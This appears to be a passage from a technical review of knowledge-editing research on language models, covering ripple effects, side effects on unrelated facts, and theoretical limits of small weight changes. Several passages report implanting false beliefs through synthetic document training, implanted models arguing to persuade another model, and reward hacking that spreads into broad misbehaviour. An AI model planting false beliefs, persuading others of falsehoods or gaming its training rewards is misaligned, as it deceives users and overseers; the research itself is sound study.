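As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are only two universities, A and B, and the corpus contains eight sentences that place a woman at A and none that place her at B. The probability that she went to A is 9/10. If 10% of A's graduates and 70% of B's are politicians, the probability that she is a politician is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.16. After an edit places her at B, the probability that she went there rises to 1,001/1,010, or about 0.99, and the probability that she is a politician rises to 0.69.

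One of the 5,000 real test cases has the same structure. The edit changes Grace Stone Coates's university to San Salvador University. Given that change, her most likely occupation in this world should change from Hollywood producer to politician. After the edit, the language model gave the new university a high probability but did not change her occupation. It also did not accept a sentence stating that the new claim about her university is true.

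The researchers edited the model by fine-tuning it with a rank-one change to the second weight matrix in its MLP blocks. ROME also makes a rank-one change, and they cite earlier work in which this kind of fine-tuning was competitive with ROME. The table shows how often, in percent, the language model's answer matched the Bayesian model's most probable answer.

| Test cases | | The edited fact | A dependent fact about the same subject | The same relation for another subject |
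|---|---|---|---|---|
| All edits | Before | 96 | 93 | 92 |
| | After | 100 | 76 | 91 |
| Edits that should change the dependent fact | Before | 90 | 97 | 91 |
| | After | 100 | 1 | 90 |

When a dependent fact should have changed, the model got it right 1% of the time. Its accuracy across all edits was 76%, because most edits don't change the most likely answer to the dependent question, so a model that ignores the consequences will still be right. A benchmark that mixed the two kinds of case would make the method look quite good. For the dependent facts that should have changed, the average gap between the language model's probability and the Bayesian one also grew, from 0.34 to 0.59, although it shrank from 0.20 to 0.04 for the edited facts.

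We would expect a score of 1% from a model that kept its old answer. In RippleEdits, by contrast, models often failed by giving a new wrong answer or abstaining. The two experiments differ in almost every respect, including model size and editing method, so it is hard to say which difference is responsible.

The Bayesian standard is exact but a little odd. It predicts Coates's occupation from her university and the occupations of people who went there, giving no special weight to sentences about her *own* occupation. This is correct in the artificial world, where each sentence about a person's job is a fresh random draw that depends on their university. In our world, someone who had often read that Coates was a Hollywood producer would have no reason to think she was a politician after learning that she had studied in San Salvador. By everyday standards, then, a language model that keeps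 her old job isn't clearly making a mistake, and the 1% figure makes it look more irrational than it is.

The logical tests avoid this difficulty because they check only whether the model's probabilities are consistent with each other, such as whether the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. The model did badly on these tests before any edit, and editing made little difference to its errors on "and", "or" and "not". Its error on sentences that call a claim true or false rose from 0.40 to 0.52. But the researchers say that the model never seems to have learned what the logical words mean, and they accept that a larger one might do better after an edit. If the model didn't understand "true" before an edit, we shouldn't expect it to infer afterward that the edited claim is true.

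## Does an edit leave unrelated facts alone?

The early papers suggest that an edit leaves unrelated facts almost unchanged. In 2022, ROME's neighbourhood scores were only a few points below those of the unedited models. If an edit can make a model place the Space Needle in Paris without changing where it places Seattle's other landmarks, the edit seems to have changed one belief and left the rest alone, as functional discreteness requires.

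Whether an edit seems to leave unrelated facts alone depends on which facts the experimenter checks. The ZSRE dataset pairs each edit with a question about an unrelated fact, and Meng and colleagues found that this test detects little damage. On GPT-2 XL, all seven editors they compared scored between 23.2 and 24.9, and the unedited model scored 24.2. CounterFact's questions about neighbouring subjects were much more sensitive. After fine-tuning, which looked harmless on ZSRE, GPT-J got nearly 90% of them wrong. But in CounterFact the model sees each question on its own, the questions cover only other subjects, and the scoring compares only two possible answers. When later researchers changed these conditions, the results got much worse.

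### Loud facts

Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, used ROME to make a small version of GPT-2 place the Louvre in Rome. When a prompt then mentioned the Louvre before "Obama was born in", the model continued with "Rome". Mentioning the Louvre also made related words such as "Vatican" more likely, which can't be detected by comparing "Paris" with "Rome". They call this problem "loud facts".

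CounterFact+ is a new version of CounterFact that puts the edited fact in front of each neighbourhood question. One edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. CounterFact then asks for Montesquieu's native language, whereas CounterFact+ first states that Darrieux's mother tongue is English and then asks the same question. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the true answer stayed more probable than the new object.

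| | GPT-2 XL, question alone | GPT-2 XL, edited fact first | GPT-J, question alone | GPT-J, edited fact first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 78 | 52 | 83 | 63 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 71 | 38 | 79 | 54 |
| ROME | 76 | 14 | 79 | 33 |
| MEMIT | 77 | 32 | 82 | 40 |

The unedited models also do worse when the edited fact comes first, possibly because language models tend to repeat recent text. So the fair comparison is between the sizes of the drops. On GPT-J, the unedited model lost 20 points, constrained fine-tuning 25, MEMIT 42 and ROME 46. ROME's 14% on GPT-2 XL is far below the 50% expected from random choice, so the edited model usually ranked the new object above the true one.

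ROME's formula may explain this, though Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues didn't test the explanation. The edited block adds its new vector whenever the model processes the subject's last token, and the gradient search chose that vector mainly to make "Rome" likely at the end of the prompt. Attention may then carry the vector to the end of the prompt even when the prompt ends with a question about Obama.

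The edited model can usually still give Montesquieu's native language if the prompt doesn't mention Darrieux first, so a loud fact does not erase its neighbours. The failure is closer to Clouseau's case than to Henry's, because the new fact influences answers it should not affect.

### Other facts about the same subject

ROME's formula protects facts about other subjects to the extent that their keys differ from the edited subject's key. It doesn't protect other facts about the edited subject, because all facts about a subject, such as the Space Needle's city, height and architect, share one key.

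In *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) trained six GPT-2-style models, with 6, 12 or 24 layers, on invented facts about 200 entities and 50 relations, so they controlled what the models knew. The models recalled about 99% of the facts. After a ROME edit, the models kept their original answers for over 99% of facts with the same relation and a different subject. For other facts about the same subject, they kept their original answers in 57% of cases at best and 17% at worst.

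The standard two-answer score, which only compares the original object with the new one, would have missed much of this. The original object still scored higher for 49% to 90% of the same-subject facts, depending on the model, so the model must have switched to a third answer in many of the other failures.

They also measured how strongly the weight change acted on each key. It acted more strongly on same-subject facts in all six models, as one would expect. But in the model that lost the most same-subject facts, the average strength was 5.9 for those facts and 4.7 for the same-relation facts, almost all of which survived. So strength alone can't fully explain which facts were lost.

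Editing a well-connected entity also did more damage than editing a less connected one when a few entities had most of the connections, which is closer to the real world, but not when the connections were spread evenly.

Language models trained on ordinary text have a similar problem. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* applied five editors to GPT-J and used RippleEdits to check facts that should have stayed the same. On average, the model's answers went from right to wrong on 64.7% of them. AlphaEdit, which is designed to protect old facts, did worst at 71.2%. These rates vary with how researchers run the benchmark, but they are far higher than the few points of damage in the 2022 tables.

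### Gradient similarity

Which facts move together when someone edits one of them? Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, proposed to predict this from the unedited model, using gradients. The gradient of a fact is a list with one number per weight, which gives how fast the probability of the fact's answer would rise if that weight increased slightly. Two facts with similar gradients depend on the same weights in the same way. For facts *x* and *y*, with questions *q* and answers *a*, the measure is

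GradSim(*x*, *y*) = cos(∇P(*aₓ* | *qₓ*), ∇P(*a_y* | *q_y*)).

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. In an invented example, a model has three weights. The gradient for "Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of the United States" is (2, 1, 0), the gradient for "DiCaprio speaks English" is (1, 2, 0), and the gradient for a fact about penguins is (0, 0, 3). The first two have a cosine of 4/5, or 0.8. If training moves the weights a small step ε along the first gradient, the probability that he speaks English rises by about 4ε, and the probability of the penguin fact stays the same. ROME and MEMIT change the weights by a different rule, so gradient similarity is only a rough guide to their effects.

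Qin and colleagues tested gradient similarity on RippleEdits, using ROME and MEMIT to edit GPT-2 XL and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 (2023). It correlated with how well the model handled an edit's consequences, with a coefficient of up to 0.85. The data points fell into two clusters, which the researchers attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits, and the gap between the clusters may account for part of the high correlation.

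The correlation held only for facts that should change. There was no significant correlation for the two criteria that concern facts that should stay the same. Gradient similarity therefore helps predict which consequences will follow from an edit, but in this test it did not predict which other facts the edit would wrongly change.

They also examined three failures, using an edit that makes DiCaprio a citizen of Syria:

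- **Negation.** The edited model completes "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria" as well. The statement and its negation have very similar gradients, and their probabilities rise almost in step.
- **Over-rippling.** Asked which language DiCaprio speaks, the model may answer "Syria" instead of "Arabic". The gradient for the wrong answer resembles that of the edited fact more than the gradient for the right answer does.
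- **Other languages.** An edit made in one language often has little effect on the same question in another. For Baichuan, a 2023 model trained on Chinese and English, the gradient similarity between the two versions was mostly near zero.

The abstract links these failures to low gradient similarity, which fits the failure across languages but not the one on negation, where similarity was very high. A better summary may be that the model shares weights between facts in a way that doesn't follow logic, with a lot of overlap between a claim and its denial but possibly almost none between a claim and its translation. If so, this is evidence for an uneven holism about storage, in which some facts overlap heavily and others hardly at all.

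### Representation shattering

The experiments so far compare answers before and after an edit. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) examines how an edit changes the model's internal representation of its subject matter. The study uses invented facts because their structure had to be known.

Their world has 2,048 entities and three rings, each containing all the entities in a different random order. Each ring has eight relations, which lead to the entity one, two, three or four places away, clockwise or anticlockwise. The training text consists of walks through this world, in which an entity is followed by a relation and then by the entity it leads to. A two-layer transformer learned to recall 94% to 99% of the facts, depending on the ring. It also correctly answered 79% to 94% of questions that combined two relations in ways it had never seen.

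The model's activations explain how it could do this. When Nishi and colleagues plotted its vectors for the entities in two dimensions, the vectors formed a ring in the right order. The model seems to have learned each entity's position in the ring, and many separate facts follow from that position.

They then used ROME to give an entity a false neighbour. The distance of an edit is the number of places between the true neighbour and the false one. To measure the distortion, they computed a table D of the distances between every pair of entity vectors, before and after the edit:

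R = ‖D(after) − D(before)‖ / ‖D(before)‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. R is 0 if every entity keeps its place relative to the others.

| Distance of the edit | Distortion, edited ring | Distortion, a ring the edit should not touch | Points of recall lost on that untouched ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 21.9 | 20.8 | 66.7 |
| 3 | 26.2 | 25.3 | 75.5 |
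| 4 | 27.9 | 27.3 | 75.4 |

Some disturbance on the edited ring is reasonable, because a new neighbour contradicts the other relations on that ring. But the other rings were disturbed about as much, even though the three orders are independent and the edit implies nothing about them.

Larger edits do more harm because of how the model stores the ring. If the false neighbour is next to the true one, the edit needs only a small change to the weights. A more distant neighbour needs a larger change, and because the same weights also position all the other entities, the edit distorts the ring. Nishi and colleagues call this representation shattering. Even edits that corrected a fact the model had wrong lowered its recall by about 22 points on average, and the more an edit distorted the ring, the more accuracy the model lost (r² = 0.905). They consider this compelling evidence, though not proof,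 that the distortion causes the loss.

A two-layer network is very fragile, and a single edit to GPT-J has a much less dramatic effect. The same study also tested a larger model, Llama 3 (2024, 8 billion parameters), using the months of the year, which also form a ring in the model's activations. The researchers used MEMIT to make 36 false edits, such as that the month eight months after January is August. As the false answers went from one month off to three, the ring became more distorted and the model's score on a general reasoning test gradually fell. The edits covered all twelve months, so the experiment is weaker evidence about what a single false edit would do.

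### Hundreds and thousands of edits

If each edit slightly disturbs other facts, the damage should add up over many edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that a repeatedly edited model first slowly loses earlier edits and other facts, then collapses. With MEMIT, the collapse began after about 1,400 edits, but the neighbourhood score had been falling all along, and long before the collapse GPT-2 XL had lost the ability to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing.

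Models edited with ROME collapsed sooner, sometimes because of a single "disabling" edit. This was partly due to a fault in the implementation. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) reports that a reworked implementation kept GPT-2 XL and GPT-J working on other tasks through long sequences of edits, though slightly fewer edits took hold.

Editing can also damage facts unrelated to the edited ones. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much more unexpected true statements became for a model after a series of edits. After 200 ROME edits to a closely connected set of facts, the increase was about the same for facts with no link to the edited ones as for facts one step away. After 200 MEMIT edits, there was almost no increase for either group.

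Computing edits together also helps preserve unrelated facts. In 2022, Meng and colleagues made 10,000 ZSRE edits to GPT-J. After the edits, the model answered 0.9% of unrelated questions correctly with ROME, which made the edits one at a time, and 26.6% with MEMIT, which made them in a single calculation. The MEMIT score is probably close to the unedited model's. The ZSRE test barely detects smaller damage, so this result doesn't rule out other changes.

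### Shielding the other facts

In theory, AlphaEdit leaves preserved facts unchanged. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the original experiments with 2,000 edits per model and mostly reproduced the original figures. They also extended the experiments to newer models and longer sequences. The table gives neighbourhood scores on CounterFact, in percent.

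| Model | Before editing | After 2,000 AlphaEdit edits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (2019) | 78.1 | 66.1 |
| GPT-J (2021) | 83.4 | 75.7 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters (2024) | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters (2024) | 85.1 | 60.0 |

On ZSRE, Llama 3's score went from 31.9 to 32.9 after the same number of edits, so the damage again doesn't show up in the score. Performance was stable up to about 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000. Long sequences of edits also harmed the models' general abilities and their handling of requests they should refuse.

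The guarantee fails in practice because there are almost no completely empty directions, and AlphaEdit has to settle for ones that the preserved keys use only slightly. Each edit therefore leaks into the old facts, and Liu and colleagues measure the leak as

‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖,

where K₀ and V₀ are the old keys and values and Δ is the total change so far. Over 2,000 edits to Llama 3 the leak kept growing, and it was often larger than MEMIT's. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) adds that the null space comes from a finite sample of keys, so it is only an approximation for facts outside the sample.

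The lack of empty directions is fairly direct evidence for holism about storage. In these layers, any change big enough to insert a new fact acts along directions that some old facts already use.

Shared storage doesn't make collapse inevitable. Liu and colleagues' method, BetaEdit, adds the keys of past edits to the facts it protects and penalises leakage directly. They prove that, for edits that don't cancel each other out, protecting past edits makes the total change to the weights smaller than ignoring them would. BetaEdit still worked after 10,000 edits on three models. On one of them, a Qwen3 model from 2025, several earlier editors scored zero on every CounterFact measure after 5,000 edits.

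### Predicting the damage

If shared storage causes the side effects, we should be able to predict them before editing anything. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, do this without gradients. They run the model on two facts and record the vector at each subject's last token, at the deepest layer that causal tracing marks as important. They score the pair by the cosine between the two vectors. This fits the toy memory described earlier, where an edit to one key disturbed another in proportion to their overlap.

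The study edited GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 with five methods, including ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, and measured how much the model's predictions for a second, unedited fact changed. Across 1,000 pairs of facts per model, the rank correlation between the score and this change was between 0.70 and 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for gradient similarity.

These correlations are probably somewhat inflated. Baser and colleagues chose the pairs to cover a wide range of movements, which tends to raise a correlation. In a second analysis of what should be the same quantity, the correlations for Llama 3 were only 0.62 to 0.71. Baser and colleagues also say that the result is correlational, and the movement they measured includes small shifts that don't change the answer.

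Facts about different subjects can also have closely overlapping vectors. In a collection of 11,427 facts, GPT-J's vector for Kate Winslet's British citizenship had a cosine above 0.7 with the vectors of 1,257 other facts. One cluster of closely overlapping facts involved 397 subjects, and 87.9% of its links were between facts about different subjects. A method that protects only other facts about Winslet would miss most of the facts that an edit to her citizenship might disturb.

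The same overlap can be useful. In the GPT-J experiments on RippleEdits, edits correctly updated more of the facts that should change with them when those facts had keys moderately close to the edited key. Edits did more damage to facts that should have stayed the same when their keys were close to the edited key, and even more when they lay in a crowded region.

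## Do the failures come from the editing method or from how the model stores facts?

ROME and most of its successors change a few matrices so that a model completes a short statement with a new answer. When the edited model misses a consequence or loses a neighbouring fact, this procedure may be to blame, and we would then learn little from the failure about how a model stores what it learned in the ordinary way. The same failures might not occur with more thorough training, a deeper edit, or a model that had already been trained to change its answers.

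### Training on thousands of documents

One way to check is to teach the new fact much more thoroughly. In synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers write several paragraphs about an imaginary world in which the fact is true, including background and likely implications. A language model turns these into thousands of documents that take the fact for granted, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers then train the target model to predict the documents' text, much as in its original training.

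Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this method to implant 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 (2024, 70 billion parameters). For each fact, they used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. For comparison, they edited the model with AlphaEdit and, separately, stated the fact in the prompt, using the most effective of 20 prompts that another model had written to be as convincing as possible.

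One of the false facts was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see whether it affected answers to questions that don't mention it, researchers asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on baking temperature because hotter ovens wear out sooner. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false temperature or the true one. Document training and prompting both did well on most facts, and AlphaEdit did badly. A model that had learned a false law of gravity from documents even changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find exoplanets.

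Slocum and colleagues challenged models that had been given a fact either in a prompt or through training on documents. They told the models that their recent training contained something false and asked them to reason from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. Prompted models often dropped the fact, while models trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the second model that it was true.

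Success depended on how plausible the fact was. The last column of the table comes from a stricter test on a smaller Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's activations to tell implanted false facts from true ones.

| Kind of false fact | Example | After document training, under challenge | Could the classifier detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
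| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually kept | No |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually kept | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Usually kept | Yes |
| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Fragile | Yes |

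The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which replaces one object with another for a given subject. The 24 facts were whole stories, so the researchers had to split each story into single claims and fit every claim into that form. Without context, a claim such as "the amendment passed by 52%–48%" has nothing to connect it to the rest of the story. With more context, the key that AlphaEdit records also reflects the extra words. Giving AlphaEdit more rewordings of each claim did not consistently improve its results. These results show that its format is a poor fit for complex facts, but they are weaker evidence about how it handles simple ones, such as which city the Space Needle is in.

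Slocum and colleagues also looked at why document training works. They kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different instructions had produced them. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of the original description. Models trained on paraphrases did about as well on direct questions as those trained on varied documents, but much worse on tests of what follows from the fact. In another experiment, they limited each weight change to rank one, as ROME does. After one pass through the documents the result was much worse than usual, but after ten passes the fact was strongly implanted. A rank-one change can therefore be enough, if the training is long and varied. (ROME also confines its change to one matrix in one layer, and adapters of the kind used here normally change matrices in many layers.)

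Much of the trouble with editing seems to come from teaching a fact through one sentence. But document training is a less clear test of ripple effects than it looks, because the documents state many of the consequences themselves. Slocum and colleagues wrote implications into their descriptions on purpose, since a bare claim leaves too much open. For example, the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law doesn't settle whether a year on Earth changes length or something keeps it the same. A model that has read safety guides and recipes for baking at 450°F may have stored many separate facts, each stated somewhere in its training text. The advantage of varied documents fits this explanation, but it fits equally well with the model having linked one new fact to more of what it already stored. The exoplanet estimate is harder to explain as a fact the model read, unless some document mentioned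 exoplanets.

Some inconsistency also remains after document training. The model that learned the inverse cube law from documents used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when the researchers asked the model to find the error in a text about the law. A small edit to one layer can't have caused this inconsistency.

Document training also has side effects. Without precautions, a model that had learned a false story about the drug Relyvrio brought it up when asked about careers in healthcare policy. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, asked models whether things were real or fictional, including known fictions such as Hogwarts and invented names such as the Ondari River. Models trained on documents about one false fact lost much of their ability to tell real things from fictional ones, although their scores on standard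 tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a LessWrong post, a model with 3 billion parameters updated related beliefs to match the new one but also changed beliefs that should have stayed the same. An 8-billion-parameter model preserved those better but didn't always update the related ones. Weight editing methods also have difficulty updating related beliefs while leaving others unchanged.

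*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found that training a model on documents could steer what it learned afterwards when the documents added a new association, but had unpredictable effects when they had to override an old one. Models that learn to exploit flaws in how their training tasks are scored, known as reward hacking, can start to misbehave much more widely. Jose and Stastny tried to prevent this by training models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The models then described reward hacking favourably, but they still misbehaved widely after later training taught them to do it.

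### An edit that comes too early

Even a well-learned fact may be out of reach at the moment the model needs it. Take the MQuAKE question about the headquarters of the employer of WALL-E's creator, and suppose that someone uses ROME on GPT-J to make the two edits, to WALL-E's creator and to the University of Glasgow's headquarters. Both edits are in layer 6. If the model answers without writing out any reasoning, it might proceed like this (the layer numbers after 6 are invented):

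1. At the last token of "WALL-E", the edited block in layer 6 adds the new creator, so the vector now carries information about James Watt.
2. A block in layer 10 looks up Watt's employer and adds information about the University of Glasgow.
3. A block in layer 15 has to look up the university's headquarters.

The information about Beijing is in layer 6, which has already run for this token. Each layer runs once, from bottom to top, so layer 6 can't use what layer 10 computed. Moving to a later token doesn't help, because attention in layer 6 can only collect what the layers below it computed for earlier tokens. The model therefore has to rely on what layers 15 and above store about the university, and those layers still link it to Glasgow.

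The edit might fail to take effect even if the timing were right. ROME fits its key to the activations that appear when the model reads the words "University of Glasgow". These words never occur in the chained question, and a vector that the model builds from "WALL-E" may not match the key.

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran et al., 2024) found evidence for this picture in unedited models. It tested them on two-step questions, such as naming the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". The models tended to identify John Lennon in early layers and look up his spouse in later ones, where the necessary knowledge was sometimes no longer available. Taking a vector from a late layer and inserting it at an earlier layer in a second run corrected up to 66% of the answers the models had got wrong. This is an upper limit, because a question counted as solved if any choice of layers worked.

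The model can bring the university back to layer 6 only by writing its name. It then processes the name from the bottom layer up, as it would in any prompt, and the edit can take effect. This explains why written reasoning helped edited models in particular. In the MQuAKE experiments, it more than doubled GPT-J's accuracy after ROME edits and made no difference to the unedited model. But the unedited model still did about twice as well as the edited one, so the depth of the edit explains only part of the gap. Depth also can't explain why, in the artificial world that Hase and colleagues built, editing someone's university failed to change the model's answer about their occupation, since that question names the person directly.

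If this account is right, a fact must be available in more than one place for the model to use it both when the prompt gives a name and when the model has to infer the name. An editor that changes the fact in only one of those places will leave the model with two answers, and the one it gives will depend on how the question is asked.

### What a small weight change can guarantee

The next, more general possibility is that no small change to the weights can be relied on to update a fact's logical consequences, whichever layer the experimenter edits. In *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026) call the opposite view, that small changes can be relied on to do this, the linear propagation assumption, and they work out mathematically what it would require.

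They give each claim *q* a score *s*(*q*), such as the log probability of the right answer. The gradient of this score is φ(*q*). If the experimenter changes the weights by a small amount Δθ, then

change in *s*(*q*) ≈ φ(*q*) · Δθ,

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. For small changes, then, the gradients settle which claims move together.

An update that makes the model more confident that Messi plays for Inter Miami should make it less confident, by the same amount, that he does not. This holds for every update only if the gradient of the denial is exactly the opposite of the gradient of the claim, φ(not *q*) = −φ(*q*), which means their cosine is −1.

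"Messi plays for Inter Miami" and "Inter Miami's players include Messi" state the same fact in opposite orders, so the probabilities a model gives them should always rise and fall together. This requires the two probabilities to have the same gradient.

An edit can freely change one fact and leave unrelated facts as they are only if that fact's gradient is not a weighted sum of the unrelated facts' gradients.

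Chang and colleagues measured the first condition in three open models (two Qwen3 models and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model). The cosine between the gradients of a claim and its denial was about 0.85. If the two gradients are of equal length, an update along the claim's gradient that raises the claim's score by one point also raises the denial's by about 0.85. This agrees with what Qin and colleagues saw after their edit to DiCaprio's citizenship. The measurement covers only the weights of the last layer and the output step, but ROME edits a much lower layer.

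Chang and colleagues then prove what the gradients must look like to satisfy all three conditions, assuming also that the logic is the same whichever entities a claim is about. Their first theorem shows that, because of negation, each gradient must be a sum of products of two factors, one that depends on the pair of entities and one that depends on the relation. Suppose the factor for Messi and Inter Miami is (1, 2) and the factor for "plays for" is (3, 1). Multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other gives the four numbers 3, 1, 6 and 2. Denying the relation turns its factor into (−3, −1), whichever player and club the claim is about, so all four numbers change sign, as required.

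Their second theorem is that the converse splits these products into two kinds. In some, order affects neither factor. In the others, the entity factor changes sign when the entities swap places, and the relation factor changes sign when the relation turns into its converse. Suppose the factor is 3 for (Ann, Ben) and −3 for (Ben, Ann), and 2 for "is a parent of" and −2 for "is a child of". "Ann is a parent of Ben" gets 3 × 2 = 6, and "Ben is a child of Ann" gets −3 × −2 = 6. "Ben is a parent of Ann" gets −6, so teaching the model the true claim would also lower the value of the reversed one.

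A network could in principle have gradients of this kind. Combining facts is harder. If there is only one possible intermediate step, a two-step question amounts to two claims joined by "and", such as "Watt works for the University of Glasgow, and the University of Glasgow has its headquarters in Beijing". Chang and colleagues require that the gradient of "*p* and *q*" depend only on the gradients of *p* and *q*, through some function *F*. They also require that if a weighted sum of gradients is zero, it stays zero when every claim in it is joined to the same further claim. They show that *F* must then be bilinear, which means that if one input is held fixed, scaling the other scales the output by the same factor, and adding two values of the other adds their outputs.

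Let *u* be the gradient of *p*. "*p* and *p*" is equivalent to *p*, so *F*(*u*, *u*) = *u*. The gradient of "not *p*" is −*u*, and "not *p* and not *p*" is equivalent to "not *p*", so *F*(−*u*, −*u*) = −*u*. But *F* is bilinear, so the minus signs cancel and *F*(−*u*, −*u*) = *F*(*u*, *u*) = *u*. This gives *u* = −*u*, which is true only if *u* is zero. In that case, no small update could change the model's view of *p*. They also show that the contradiction remains if negation only approximately flips the gradient's sign, unless *F* becomes increasingly unstable.

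The theorem depends most on its requirement about weighted sums, which is open to question. The gradients of *p* and "not *p*" add up to zero, so the requirement implies that those of "*p* and *q*" and "not *p* and *q*" do too. Any update that raises the probability of one of these joint claims would then have to lower the other's. But if you toss two fair coins and learn that the second landed heads, the probability that both are heads rises from 25% to 50%, and so does the probability that the first is tails and the second is heads. So although the theorem shows that its three requirements can't all hold together, even a perfectly rational person would break this one whenever they learned *q*.

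Chang and colleagues describe their conditions as deliberately strict. The conditions require consistency under every possible small update, so the theorems don't cover a method that searches for a particular update with the right consequences, or a larger change that alters the gradients themselves. The researchers say a model that fails their test might still propagate facts in these ways. Document training takes thousands of steps, and the theorems would apply to it step by step only if the gradients stayed nearly constant throughout. The analysis does explain why a single small edit isn't guaranteed to produce consistent results. For negation, the cosine of 0.85 is better evidence than the theorems that the problem lies in the model, because it was measured on the unedited weights.

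### The reversal curse

Models also struggle with the converse of a fact after ordinary training. In 2023 Berglund and colleagues found that language models that learn "A is B" from their training text often can't answer a question that requires "B is A", a failure they called the reversal curse. They fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as that a man named Uriah Hawthorne composed a work called *Abyssal Melodies*. When they reversed the order and asked who had composed the work, the models gave the right name no more probability than a random one.

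They also found the effect in GPT-4, with facts learned during its original training. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could answer that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but often couldn't say who her son was. This comparison is less controlled than the one with invented facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knows the order in which GPT-4's training text presented each pair.

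The models could reverse a fact given in the prompt but had trouble reversing one stored in their weights, and no editing method was involved. ROME's edits also work in only one direction, so in this respect they reproduce a limitation the model already had.

Chang and colleagues list the problem among the persistent failures of language models in 2026. They mention a 2025 hypothesis that it comes from difficulty with variable binding, or keeping track of which entity fills which role. Reading in both directions doesn't automatically fix it. The diffusion models that Guo, Mao and Guo edited became much better at reversed questions only when the edit was fitted to both directions.

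The reversal curse is probably easy to miss for famous facts, since the training text is likely to contain them in both orders. The same may be true of facts taught through document training, because thousands of varied documents about one fact will usually state it both ways. A model could then answer correctly in both directions while storing two associations, where we would say a person holds one belief.

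The reversal curse is strong evidence that missed consequences don't come only from crude editing tools. It doesn't show how much of the failure comes from how the model stores facts and how much from how it learns them. Training a model only to predict the next word doesn't particularly push it to learn the reverse of a sentence, and training the same network another way might lead it to store the fact in a form that works in both directions.

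### Models that were never taught to revise

An edit might also fail because the model has no procedure for revising its beliefs, a possibility Hase and colleagues include among their open problems. Fine-tuning on a few input-output pairs makes the model produce the new outputs, but they see no reason why this should trigger any revision process the model may have learned. If the model has no such process, we would expect failures even when the weights are unchanged, and training the model to revise its beliefs should reduce them.

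*DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) tests the first of these predictions with short logic puzzles. The study gave small models a set of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed, then added, removed or contradicted one premise and asked again. Qwen3-1.7B was right in 67% of cases before the change and 47% after it. It was always right when a new premise supported the conclusion, and always wrong when the change removed that support or added a fact that defeated the conclusion. When its first answer was correct but should have changed, it kept that answer 60% of the time. The larger Qwen3-4B did the same, and Phi-4-mini did much better (95% before and 85% after). The evidence is thin, with 20 or 30 puzzles per model, and the models had to choose a label without writing out any reasoning.

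Larger models that reason in writing before they answer also have trouble. Feng and colleagues found that, in some settings, models did worse when the prompt supplied correct facts than when it supplied no new facts.

More reasoning doesn't necessarily lead a model to question what it has stored. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and told it to examine its knowledge critically at increasing length before answering. Up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning made almost no difference, and beyond that the model mostly repeated itself. In one case its reasoning included the usual advice to bake cakes at 350°F but still concluded that 450°F was right. The model rarely reversed a view it had reached early in its reasoning. The researchers suspect that current training for reasoning doesn't reward models for criticising their own firmly held beliefs.

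Weight edits can also damage a model's reasoning. In *CRANE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited Vision-R1, which looks at an image and writes out its reasoning in a fixed format before answering. None of its outputs kept the format after fine-tuning or after two other methods that train new weights. A method that stores edits in a lookup table preserved the format in 0.5% of outputs, and in-context editing preserved it in 85.5%. The standard test had missed the problem because it supplies the expected answer token by token, so the model never writes out its reasoning.

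Even when the format survived, the model could reject the edit in its reasoning. In one example, the image shows the distinctive central library of Mexico's national university, and the edited fact is that the building is Brasenose College, Oxford. The model described the building correctly, noted the conflict and went with the image. In one test of in-context editing, the model based its answer on the new fact 57.2% of the time when the image was compatible with the edit and 10.8% of the time when the image contradicted it. Huang and colleagues count this as a failure, but a person in the same position would also doubt the claim about Oxford. Weighing an unexplained assertion against a photograph is closer to belief revision than anything an edit to one matrix produces.

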